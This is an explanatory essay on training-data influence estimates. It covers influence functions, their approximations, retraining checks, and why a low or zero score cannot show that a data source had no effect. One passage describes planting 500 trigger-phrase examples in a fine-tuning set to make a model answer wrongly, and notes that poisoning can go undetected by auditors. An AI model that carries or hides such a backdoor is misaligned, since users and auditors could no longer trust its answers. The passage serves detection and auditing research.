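# How reliable training-data influence estimates are, and whether they can show that a data source had no effect

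## What an influence estimate claims and what "no effect" can mean

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behavior back to its training data. Each method gives every training example an influence score, which estimates how much that example changed some measured output of the model. The idea grew out of statistics, where the original worry was that one odd data point could pull a fitted line away from all the others (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). Researchers now apply these methods to language models with enormous training sets, and people use the scores to argue that a body of text did or didn't matter to a model.

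Suppose a company licenses a newspaper's archive, trains a language model on it along with much other text, and later states that the archive had no effect on the model's political answers. OpenAI (2024) made a similar claim in response to a lawsuit by The New York Times, writing that the newspaper's content "didn't meaningfully contribute to the training of our existing models". Whether such a claim is true depends on what "no effect" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and each needs different evidence.

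### Training, loss and seeds

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer sets those numbers using a body of text called the training set. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a copyright ruling in a case against Meta, describes this process in simple terms as taking a piece of text, removing a word, predicting it, updating the model according to whether the prediction was right, and repeating these steps billions or trillions of times.

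The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. An article in the archive affects the model through these small changes, which are combined with the changes from the rest of the training data, and the finished model contains no record of which changes came from the archive.

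To measure influence on "political answers", an analyst has to pick queries (single test inputs, such as a question about a tax bill) and a behaviour to measure on them. These choices can determine whether the analyst finds an effect. Suppose the company's model gives a certain answer a probability of 0.9, and a model trained without the archive gives it 0.7. The loss on that answer is 0.11 with the archive and 0.36 without it, which is a clear effect. But an analyst who records only each model's most likely answer finds no effect, because that answer is the same for both. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the answer-based approach to a related problem, the influence of information in a prompt. The experimenters withhold one piece of information, sample four new answers, and look for a change. Under that definition, information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given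 anyway is non-influential.

Training also starts from random parameters and uses the texts in a random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, which may well disagree on some political questions. A difference between one model trained with the archive and one trained without it is therefore not enough to show that the archive had an effect.

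### Influence, similarity and provenance

Influence is a counterfactual: it concerns what the model would have done without the data. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, put the question as how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular example. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, write the removal effect of a set of examples S on a behaviour B as

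removal effect of S = average over seeds of [B(model trained on everything) − B(model trained without S)]

They use the same seeds with and without the data, and hold the model design, optimiser and evaluation fixed. They stress that the result applies to this removal under this training procedure and isn't an intrinsic property of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise list things that can change an example's influence, including the model architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the seed. If the company drops two other newspapers from next year's model, this year's finding about the archive may not carry over.

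The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a small test of the counterfactual. It replaced Italy with Canada in training examples, which taught a model, for instance, that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. It then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each such entity, retrained the model, and measured how often it still gave the false answers. The false answers were rarer when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had.

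Retraining once for every example is infeasible for a large model, so most influence scores are estimates of what retraining would show. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), which scores training data for the Ariel space mission, interprets values near zero as negligible impact. The newspaper company would need to interpret them the same way, which is justified only as far as the estimates are accurate. Scoring a whole archive adds another problem, because a source's score is usually the sum of its examples' scores. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects, so an archive of a hundred thousand articles might get a tiny total score even if it had a substantial effect on the model.

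A training text can resemble a model's answer without having influenced it, although people often treat similarity as influence. An answer about an election, for example, can resemble a newspaper report but come entirely from an encyclopaedia. A text can also influence answers it doesn't resemble, as a column with no politics in it could if it shifted the tone of political answers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that retrieves the training texts whose internal representations are closest to its output. The paper explicitly does not call this influence, because measuring influence would require estimating how the output would change if the model were retrained on different data.

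Provenance, the record of where data came from, can establish that the archive was in the training set, but not that it affected the model.

Bouadi and colleagues compared provenance, similarity and influence directly. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of how it had been generated, and measured performance by ROC-AUC, a ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Some tasks contained a planted shortcut, a misleading clue. Among these tasks, which all had the same provenance, removing those with the highest influence scores lowered performance on a shortcut test by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for removing an equal number at random. Tasks with the same origin evidently differed in their effect. Similarity was a worse guide to a task's effect. Removing the tenth of all tasks ranked highest by a similarity measure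 raised ordinary performance by 0.002, while removing a random tenth lowered it by 0.004. Differences that small could be noise (random removals of 5% varied by about 0.004 between runs), but they don't support using similarity as a stand-in for influence. The study used one small model and artificial data, so the sizes of the effects shouldn't be expected to transfer to a language model.

### The sign of a score

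Papers disagree on whether a positive influence score means that a training example helped or harmed the model. An archive article that lowers the model's loss on a correct political answer would have a positive score under the convention used in *RelatIF* (2020) and by Hammoudeh and Lowd. It would have a negative score under Zhu and Cangelosi's convention, which records how the loss changes when the article gets more weight. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) also treats positive scores as harmful. In its example, a model misread a handwritten 4 as a 2. The training images of 2s that contributed to the error have positive scores, and the images of 4s that counteracted it have negative scores.

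Other scores don't indicate whether an example's effect is good or bad. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a positive score as one that reinforces the behaviour, whatever the behaviour is. If the behaviour is a false statement about a politician, the articles that encourage the falsehood get positive scores. In the Ariel work, which scores the predicted value rather than the loss, a positive score means that removing the example raises the prediction.

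An analyst who wants to remove the articles that most encouraged an answer will instead remove those that most discouraged it if they read the signs backwards. Bouadi and colleagues reverse the sign where necessary so that a larger score always means a larger contribution to the reported behaviour. Anyone publishing scores could do the same, or state the direction in words ("removal raises the loss").

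Positive and negative influence scores can also cancel. If half the archive's articles push answers towards one party and half towards the other, the archive's total score can be close to zero even though every article affects the answers. The company could then truthfully report a total near zero and still be wrong to say that the articles had no effect.

### Four meanings of "no effect"

The simplest meaning of "no effect" is non-membership, that the archive was not in the training data. The invented company can't mean this about a model it trained on the archive, though it could mean it about an older model from before the licence. A data log showing that even one article from the archive was used in the training run would refute the claim. A low influence score can't establish non-membership, since a text can be in the training set and change nothing. A publisher's own file could also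 be missing from a training set while its articles are present. OpenAI wrote that the Times passages its model had reproduced appeared to come from years-old articles that had spread to third-party websites. Membership wasn't in dispute in the Meta case, where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that datasets Meta had downloaded contained all the plaintiffs' books, at least 666 copies in total.

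A company might instead mean that removing the archive leaves a named behaviour exactly unchanged. Refuting this takes more than one retrained model with different answers. It requires retraining without the archive under enough seeds to show a difference that seeds alone would not produce. Retraining can never establish that the effect is exactly zero, because a comparison that finds no difference may have had too few runs to detect one. The result also depends on which behaviour the company names. Removing the archive could move answers on immigration one way and answers on tax the other, while the overall political slant stays the same. That would refute a claim about answers on tax but not one about overall slant.

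A more modest claim is that removing the archive changes the behaviour by less than a stated margin. For example, the share of answers favouring the governing party might move by less than one percentage point. A removal effect larger than the margin refutes the claim. If the plausible range includes effects both smaller and larger than the margin, the claim is neither proven nor refuted. Retraining can support such a claim, provided the company set the margin before seeing the results.

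A similar claim has already appeared in the litigation against Meta. jmason.ie's *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025) quotes press coverage in which an expert witness for Meta put the influence of a single book at less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, "a meaningless change no different from noise". The figure is a bound on the effect, but whether an effect can be told from noise also depends on the measurement. If benchmark scores vary by 2% from seed to seed, a real effect of 1% is also hard to distinguish from noise. Because the figure covers only one book's effect on benchmark scores, it has little bearing on what books contribute as a class. It is compatible with a Meta employee's statement, quoted in the court's order, that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

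The strongest meaning of "no effect" is that the archive contributes nothing in any combination with other sources. Suppose the archive and two other newspapers all carry the same agency reports. Removing only the archive leaves the model's answers unchanged, because the other two newspapers still supply the reports, but removing all three changes the answers. One such combination, in which adding the archive makes a difference, is enough to refute the claim. Deng and colleagues describe a class of methods built for this broader question, which measure what an example adds to many different subsets of the training data as well as what its removal does to the full set. Proving the claim outright is close to hopeless, because just 20 other sources give 1,048,576 combinations to try, each needing its own training runs.

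These claims differ in strength. If a source adds nothing to any combination of sources, removing it from the full training set also changes nothing, and if removing it changes nothing, its effect is within any margin. The reverse inferences don't hold. Evidence that a company's archive moved answers by less than one percentage point doesn't, by itself, show that the archive contributed nothing.

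### Who makes such claims, and how to check one

Much of the demand for influence estimates comes from ordinary engineering. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe training sets full of mislabelled and anomalous examples, and a developer investigating a bad prediction wants to know which examples caused it and which to leave alone. They also describe poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to manipulate particular predictions. If a developer wrongly concludes that the planted examples had no effect, they stay in the training set. Safety auditors face a similar risk when they conclude that a fine-tuning file did not weaken a model's refusals.

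Influence estimates could affect payments and legal disputes. Deng and colleagues list a data economy among the uses of attribution, but if rights holders were paid only according to removal effects, two archives with identical contents could each earn nothing. Meta (2025) said in a court brief that experiments on the potential impact of training data are standard practice, and that it had used material from LibGen, an online library of pirated books, to see whether the data would change benchmark performance. In a copyright or licensing dispute, the developer has an interest in finding that any one source had little effect and the rights holder has the opposite interest, so it matters that the claim is precise enough for either side to test.

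To check a claim about the newspaper archive, the analyst first writes down which files, behaviour and queries it covers, and which meaning of "no effect" it uses. The analyst can then compute influence scores and compare their predictions with models retrained on different subsets of the data. Any pattern in the scores has to be stronger than the patterns that appear under randomly assigned labels, and has to hold on data kept out of the analysis. The method should also detect a known effect, which requires data whose effect someone has already established by adding or removing it. Next, the analyst tests the claim directly by retraining without the archive and comparing the change with the margin, then looks for other sources that could have taken the archive's place. Some claims, especially non-membership, need evidence other than influence scores. The analyst should word the finding only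 after these checks, and limit it to the meaning of "no effect" that was tested.

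## Computing influence scores and ranking training examples

Most methods compute influence scores from an already trained model instead of retraining it. The best-known method is the influence function, a technique from robust statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought into machine learning. Most other methods approximate influence functions or drop one of their assumptions.

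### Deriving the influence function

Let θ be the model's parameters, n the number of training examples and J(θ) the average loss over them. If training has found the parameters θ* that minimize J, the gradient of J is zero there, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower the loss further. A point with zero gradient is called a stationary point.

Now give one training example z some extra weight ε. In the notation of Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, the quantity that training minimises becomes

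J(θ) + (ε/n) · L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to 0 gives the original training objective, 1 counts the example twice, and −1 removes it. The best parameters shift as ε changes, so call them θ(ε). For every ε they are a stationary point of the new objective, which means that

∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/n) · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for "the gradient of". When ε moves slightly away from zero, both terms change, and the two changes have to cancel. The second term changes at the rate g/n, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ*. The first term changes because the parameters move. Its rate is H times the rate at which they move, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records how each entry of the gradient responds to each parameter. Solving for the movement gives

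rate of change of θ = −(1/n) · H⁻¹g

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Removal takes ε from 0 to −1, so the parameters move by about (1/n) · H⁻¹g. The last step turns this movement into a change in the behaviour B on a query. If b is the gradient of B with respect to the parameters, then

B without z − B with z ≈ (1/n) · bᵀH⁻¹g

The expression bᵀH⁻¹g is the dot product of b and H⁻¹g, the single number you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products.

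In this formula, g measures the strength and direction of the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the average loss curves little and small where it curves sharply. The query gradient b measures how much that change affects the behaviour. Statisticians call the estimate first-order because it assumes that the parameters keep changing at their initial rate until the example is fully removed.

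A positive score here means that removing an example raises B. Bouadi and colleagues use the opposite sign. Many papers also drop the factor 1/n, as Hong and colleagues do in their final formula. This doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the scale of the scores. With a million training examples, a score of 500 would then mean a change of 0.0005 in B.

According to Zhu and Cangelosi, analysts usually compute H⁻¹b once for each query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. This avoids applying the inverse Hessian separately to every training example.

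### An example with four numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and its training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², training sets θ to the mean, which is 3. The behaviour is θ itself, so b is 1. The gradient on x is θ − x, the Hessian is 1 and n is 4, so the first-order effect of removing x is (3 − x)/4. The exact effect is the mean of the remaining three numbers minus 3.

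| Number removed | New mean | Exact effect | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | −0.75 |

The first-order effects have the right signs and the right order, but they are a quarter too small. The first-order formula ignores that removing one number raises the weight of each remaining number in the mean from a quarter to a third. The error would be negligible for removing a single article from a million.

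The error in first-order estimates grows with the share of the data removed, however. Removing 1 and 2 together raises the mean to 4.5, a change of +1.5, while their first-order effects add up to only +0.75. For a mean, the true effect of removing k numbers out of n is always n/(n − k) times the first-order total, so removing a source that supplies half the data has twice the estimated effect. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that, for models in general, removing a group can change the best parameters so much that the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate. Adding second-order terms brought the paper's estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

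### Why a total of zero doesn't mean "no effect"

Both sets of effects in the table sum to zero. For the exact effects this is special to averages. For first-order scores it holds for any model, provided that training has reached a stationary point. Writing g₁ to gₙ for the gradients of the n training examples, the sum of all their scores is

(1/n) · bᵀH⁻¹g₁ + … + (1/n) · bᵀH⁻¹gₙ = bᵀH⁻¹ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n = bᵀH⁻¹ · ∇J(θ*) = 0

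The factor bᵀH⁻¹ is the same for every example, so it comes out of the sum. This leaves the average of the training gradients, which is the gradient of J and is zero at a stationary point.

If all four numbers form one source, its influence scores add up to zero, but removing it leaves the model with nothing to average. The scores for 1, 2 and 6 also add up to zero, and removing those three numbers leaves the mean unchanged at 3. So a total of zero can't by itself show that a source had no effect.

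Each source's total is therefore also equal and opposite to the total of everything else. In the example, the source containing 1, 2 and 3 gets +0.75 and the number 6 gets −0.75. But removing the first three actually raises the mean by 3, while removing the 6 lowers it by 1. Even if the newspaper archive made up most of a training set, its total would be only as large as the total for the small remainder.

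Real training runs meet the condition only roughly. When training stops early, the average gradient is not quite zero, and the scores sum to bᵀH⁻¹ applied to the leftover gradient. Many developers also use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which makes the average gradient of the examples balance the gradient of the penalty instead of reaching zero. But the proof would work with any other matrix in place of H⁻¹, because that matrix would also factor out of the sum, so the result also holds for most approximations to the influence function.

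### Approximating the Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so nobody stores or inverts it directly. Training a neural network also rarely ends at a true minimum. The Hessian at the endpoint may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and then the derivation no longer applies.

The standard remedy starts by replacing H with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, G, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but omits the curvature of the network itself. For the usual language-model loss, G has no negative eigenvalues. Damping then adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of G so that the result can always be inverted. In the four-number example, G equals H, and setting λ to 1 would halve every score.

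Even the damped matrix is too large to invert whole. One option is LiSSA, an iterative method that starts from a guess at the product of the inverse and b and keeps correcting it. Each correction needs only the product of the matrix with a single list of numbers, but Zhu and Cangelosi report that accurate results often take thousands of iterations. K-FAC and EK-FAC impose a simpler structure instead. Hong and colleagues break K-FAC into three approximations:

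1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix.
2. Ignore interactions between layers of the network, so that each layer has its own block to invert.
3. Within a layer, assume that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs. The block then reduces to a product of two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the third step replaces a block of about 280 trillion entries with two matrices of about 17 million each. The assumption behind it is often false, since an input pattern that strongly activates a layer may also produce large errors. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by keeping the directions that K-FAC found and remeasuring how much the gradients vary along each one. It does not correct errors in the directions themselves.

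To test how much these shortcuts matter, Hong and colleagues compared the approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. The largest part of the error came from K-FAC's estimates of the variation along each direction, which EK-FAC corrects. Small networks make this comparison feasible, but the results are only weak evidence of which error dominates in a large language model. Influence functions have nevertheless been used on large language models for some years, including models with 50 billion parameters.

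### What damped scores estimate

Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix make the calculation possible, but they also change what the scores estimate. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) identified this new quantity in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* and called it the proximal Bregman response function. Later researchers still use their account.

Let θˢ be the parameters at which training actually stopped. The response function gives the parameters that minimise

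average of D(new outputs, old outputs) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖² + (ε/n) · L(z, θ)

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. These changes are measured by the Bregman divergence D, which is the loss at the new outputs minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old outputs. For the squared-error loss in the four-number example, D is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The second term penalises movement of the parameters, weighted by the damping λ. The third term changes the weight of example z, as before.

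Both penalties are zero at θˢ and never negative, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. The finished model therefore minimizes the first two terms even if training stopped early, and the derivation works again. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this objective. The formula is exact for a tiny change in the weight of z but is still a linear extrapolation for full removal, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an approximation to the response function.

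A damped score thus estimates how the finished model would change if someone raised its loss on one example while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to where they were. The newspaper company would instead want to know what a model trained from the start without the archive would be like. That model could end up far from the finished one, which is a difference the two penalties rule out.

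### Gradient similarity, TracIn and compressed gradients

Leaving out the inverse Hessian takes the least computation and reduces the score to bᵀg, the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score also has a counterfactual meaning, because up to a constant it estimates how the query would change if the finished model took one more training step on the example. The score lacks the adjustment for curvature, which, according to *Steering by Influence*, favours influence specific to the concept in question over directions that disturb the model broadly.

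TracIn, a method from 2020, computes the same dot product at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), weights each result by the learning rate, and adds them up. An article that mattered early in training can therefore score highly even if its gradient has since shrunk to almost nothing. TracIn scores don't have to sum to zero, because earlier checkpoints are not stationary points. Under plain gradient descent, each training step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the average gradient, so adding up all the examples' contributions at every step roughly gives the total change in the query's loss over the run.

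Storage becomes the main obstacle for large models. A million training gradients with a billion entries each contain 10¹⁵ numbers in total. TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient to a much shorter vector by random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model of its own gradients and combines scores from several trained models to reduce some of the variation between seeds. TrackStar also rescales gradients to a common length. This prevents a few examples with huge gradients from ranking at the top for every query, but the score then no longer reflects how much removing an example would change the model.

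### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model's parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained first on one dataset and then on another. An influence function computed on both datasets assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but the second stage may have made the model forget some of what it learned from the first dataset. The newspaper company would have this problem if it trained a model on the archive and then fine-tuned it on conversations.

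Unrolling methods follow the run step by step instead. In the version called SGD-influence, the effect of leaving an example out of one step is approximately

η · bᵀ · (I − η′H′) ⋯ (I − η″H″) · g

Here η is the learning rate at that step, g is the example's gradient at that step, and I is the identity matrix. Each bracket carries the disturbance through one later step, using that step's learning rate and Hessian. The brackets shrink the disturbance in directions where the loss curves sharply, so an early example's contribution can fade before training ends. The target is the result of repeating the run with the same seed and batches but leaving one example out of one update, which *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls trajectory-specific leave-one-out.

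The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a matching formula for AdamW. At the highest learning rate they tried, it raised the estimates' rank correlation with actual reruns of a small GPT-2 model from 0.37 to 0.73.

Full unrolling requires storing the intermediate results of every training step. SOURCE (an acronym, unrelated to sources of data) avoids this by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and Hessians as constant on average within each one. Its developers used six checkpoints. If training has converged on a fixed objective, the result is close to that of an ordinary influence function.

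MAGIC instead computes the exact first-order derivative along one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) tested it on small language models learning arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite, and capping them produced scores that predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. Over windows of 100 steps, the scores were accurate for the run they were computed on, but their rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated with those from a run with another seed (0.09 or less). A removal effect is an average over seeds, so even a perfect score for one run may predict it poorly.

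### Methods that sample or fit many models

Some methods avoid derivatives of this kind. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples many parameter settings near the trained ones and replaces the inverse Hessian with statistics of the losses at those settings. If the loss on an article and the loss on a query tend to rise and fall together across the samples, giving the article more weight should lower the loss on the query. The score estimates the change in the average behaviour of these neighbouring models.

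To build a datamodel, the analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's behaviour on the query, and fits a linear equation that predicts the behaviour from which examples were in the subset. The weight on each example is its score. The score describes the average difference an example makes across many subsets, which may not equal the effect of removing it from the full training set. The method's weakness is that it takes a lot of compute, because it needs a trained model for every subset.

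Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the linear equation but replace the retrained models with imitations. For each subset they learn a small adjustment to the internal activity of one frozen model, designed to mimic the effect of training on that subset. They then look for the scores w that minimise

½ · ‖y − Mw‖² + λ · ‖w‖₁

where y lists the measured responses, M records which examples were in which subset, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the scores. The penalty is necessary because the largest experiment had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples, so countless sets of scores would fit the responses equally well. The paper describes the adjustments as fitted to actual retraining responses, but its training procedure uses no retrained models. The scores are only as good as the imitation.

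### Which change each method estimates

| Method | Change that the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Classical influence function | Retraining to a new optimum after a tiny change in an example's weight, extended to full removal |
| Damped influence function, including EK-FAC | A local adjustment of the finished model that keeps its outputs and parameters close to their old values |
| Gradient similarity | One more training step on the example |
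| TracIn | Such steps at several points in training, added together |
| SGD-influence, SOURCE and MAGIC | The same training run with the example left out or given less weight |
| Bayesian influence function | A shift in the average behaviour of nearby models |
| Datamodels | The average difference the example makes across random subsets |
| STRIDE | The same, with imitated models in place of retrained ones |

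Li and colleagues argue that when two influence methods disagree, they are often estimating different things, although people usually blame approximation error. They define an influence claim by three choices: the model behaviour, the change made to the training example, and the training process that follows the change. Two methods that disagree can both be right if they differ in any of these choices, but if all three match, at least one method is inaccurate.

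To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues used logistic regression, a model simple enough for them to compute the answers almost exactly. They trained it on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

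They first compared exact removal with giving the example extra weight. The agreement was 0.980 at the smallest weight, 0.00001, and fell steadily to 0.771 at the largest, 0.1. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is usual, the smallest weight corresponds to a fifth of an extra copy of the image and the largest to 2,000 extra copies, so some disagreement is expected. Even at the smallest weight, about a fifth of the scores had mismatched signs.

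Changing the training process made a far larger difference. The agreement between rankings based on a single training step and rankings based on the inverse Hessian was only 0.043. Gradient similarity and influence functions can therefore produce almost unrelated lists for the same model and query, even when both are calculated without serious error.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals. The agreement between removal and extra weight was near zero throughout, at −0.052 for a weight of 0.001 and 0.060 for a weight of 0.1. The removal was local, meaning that it readjusted the trained network rather than training a new one from scratch. The signs also agreed for only 5% to 11% of the images, far below the half expected by chance. This may be because the network hadn't fully converged, so that any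 readjustment moved its answers in much the same direction whichever image had changed. The result is a good reason not to treat a reweighting score as a removal effect in a neural network, but it doesn't show which of the two would better predict the results of full retraining.

The choice of behaviour matters in language models too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. They used TracIn to find those 500. Its average precision was 0.872 when the behaviour was the model's preference for the wrong answer, but 0.104 when the behaviour was the loss on the explanation before the answer. A random ranking scored 0.105. An auditor who measured only the second behaviour could have concluded that the planted examples had no effect.

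### From scores to a ranking and a source total

To rank the training examples for one query, the analyst sorts them by score. Li and colleagues use descending order, so the examples whose specified change would most raise the behaviour come first and those whose change would most lower it come last. The examples with the least estimated effect have scores near zero and fall in the middle of the list. To find the most influential examples in either direction, an analyst has to sort by the absolute value of the score.

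Averaging influence scores across several queries lets a query with large gradients dominate, and it lets opposite effects on different queries cancel. Dagli and colleagues instead ranked the examples for each query and merged the rankings to select data for a set of language tasks. Merged rankings are useful for choosing examples, but they contain no effect sizes, so even the top-ranked example may have had no noticeable effect.

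A source's total score for a query is the sum of its examples' scores for that query. Ranks can't be used instead, because adding them up doesn't give an effect. A claim about a source as a whole concerns this total rather than the average score per example. For example, an archive of 100,000 articles with an average score of 0.00001 has a total of 1, while a file of ten examples with an average of 0.01 has a total of 0.1. The archive's total is ten times the file's, even though its articles are a thousand times less influential on average.

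### Other misleading zeros

A score can also be zero because the query gradient is zero. In the example with four numbers, the behaviour could be the loss on a query whose correct answer is 3. The model's estimate is exactly 3, so the loss is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is also zero. Every number then gets a first-order score of zero, even though removing the 6 would move the estimate to 2 and raise the loss to 0.5. The same problem can arise with queries that a model already answers with near certainty.

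Some analysts normalise the scores before reporting them. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) subtracts the training-set mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Raw scores of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. A normalised score of zero therefore means that an example's score is average, not that the example had no effect. Normalised scores also sum to zero over the training set whether or not training converged.

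Sparse methods such as STRIDE produce exact zeros by design. In the simplest case, a penalty like STRIDE's reduces the size of every score by a fixed amount and sets any score smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0. A hundred thousand articles with effects just below the threshold would therefore get a total score of zero. In pre-training experiments with more than a million examples, Dagli and colleagues found that a typical query had only 53 to 56 non-zero scores. In fine-tuning, 60% to 68% of the scores were exactly zero. Their mathematical guarantee that the method recovers the right scores assumes that few examples matter and that effects add up, so the zeros aren't evidence that few examples matter.

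Dagli and colleagues also ran a test in which some of STRIDE's zero scores look wrong. They fine-tuned models on web text mixed with 100 copies of each of a set of mathematics problems. The models then solved 82% to 90% of these leaked problems, compared with 10% to 12% of the others. For each leaked problem, the researchers checked whether its training copy was among the 100 highest or 100 lowest STRIDE scores. It was for only 32.6% of them, and even that figure includes copies to which STRIDE assigned no influence, because the lowest scores were exact zeros. Removing one copy out of 100 might change very little, so a zero could be accurate for that copy but badly misleading about the leak as a whole.

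In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models, positive and negative scores cancelled within a source of worked examples, which show a calculation step by step. The source's average score was close to zero, but its blocks were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% as their share of the data would predict. When the researchers withheld the worked examples over eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. Cancellation may not fully explain the mismatch between the average score and the deletion result, because the scores covered windows of 100 steps and the deletion lasted much longer. The worked examples also had the same format as the test. Still, an auditor who looked only at the average would have dismissed the one source the model needed to learn the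 task. Reporting each source's share of the highest and lowest scores next to its total makes such cases visible.

A source may also have a total of zero because nobody scored it. Analysts often score only part of the training set to save time. Li and colleagues scored 1,000 of their 20,000 FashionMNIST images, which was enough to compare methods but left the other 19,000 without estimates. If an analyst scores a random 5% of a training set, a source with 20 articles has about a 36% chance of being missed entirely. Software that fills the gap with a zero makes the source appear to have had no effect. The analyst should leave an unscored source's entry blank, or draw a separate sample from every source that the claim covers.

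## Checking scores against retrained models

Every method in the previous section predicts how some change to the training data would affect the model. The direct way to check a prediction is to make the change, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. A few hundred retrained models are enough to test all the scores together. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes as a standard metric for attribution methods.

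### Computing the LDS

The analyst computes the LDS in five steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Half of the training set is a common choice.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, usually with several seeds, and record the average behaviour on each query.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it. The scores need a sign convention in which a higher score means that including the example raises the behaviour.
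4. For each query, rank the subsets by predicted behaviour and by actual behaviour, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
5. Average the correlations over all queries.

The training set from the previous section, with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, is small enough to do this by hand. The behaviour is the mean. With their signs flipped to describe inclusion instead of removal, the first-order scores are −0.5, −0.25, 0 and +0.75. There are six subsets of two numbers:

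| Subset | Sum of scores | Mean after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 6 | +0.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 6 | +0.5 | 4 |
| 3 and 6 | +0.75 | 4.5 |

Both columns put the subsets in the same order, so the LDS is 1. It would still be 1 if every score were a thousand times smaller, because the LDS depends only on the order. A high LDS therefore doesn't support a claim about the size of an effect, such as that an archive moved a model's answers by less than one percentage point.

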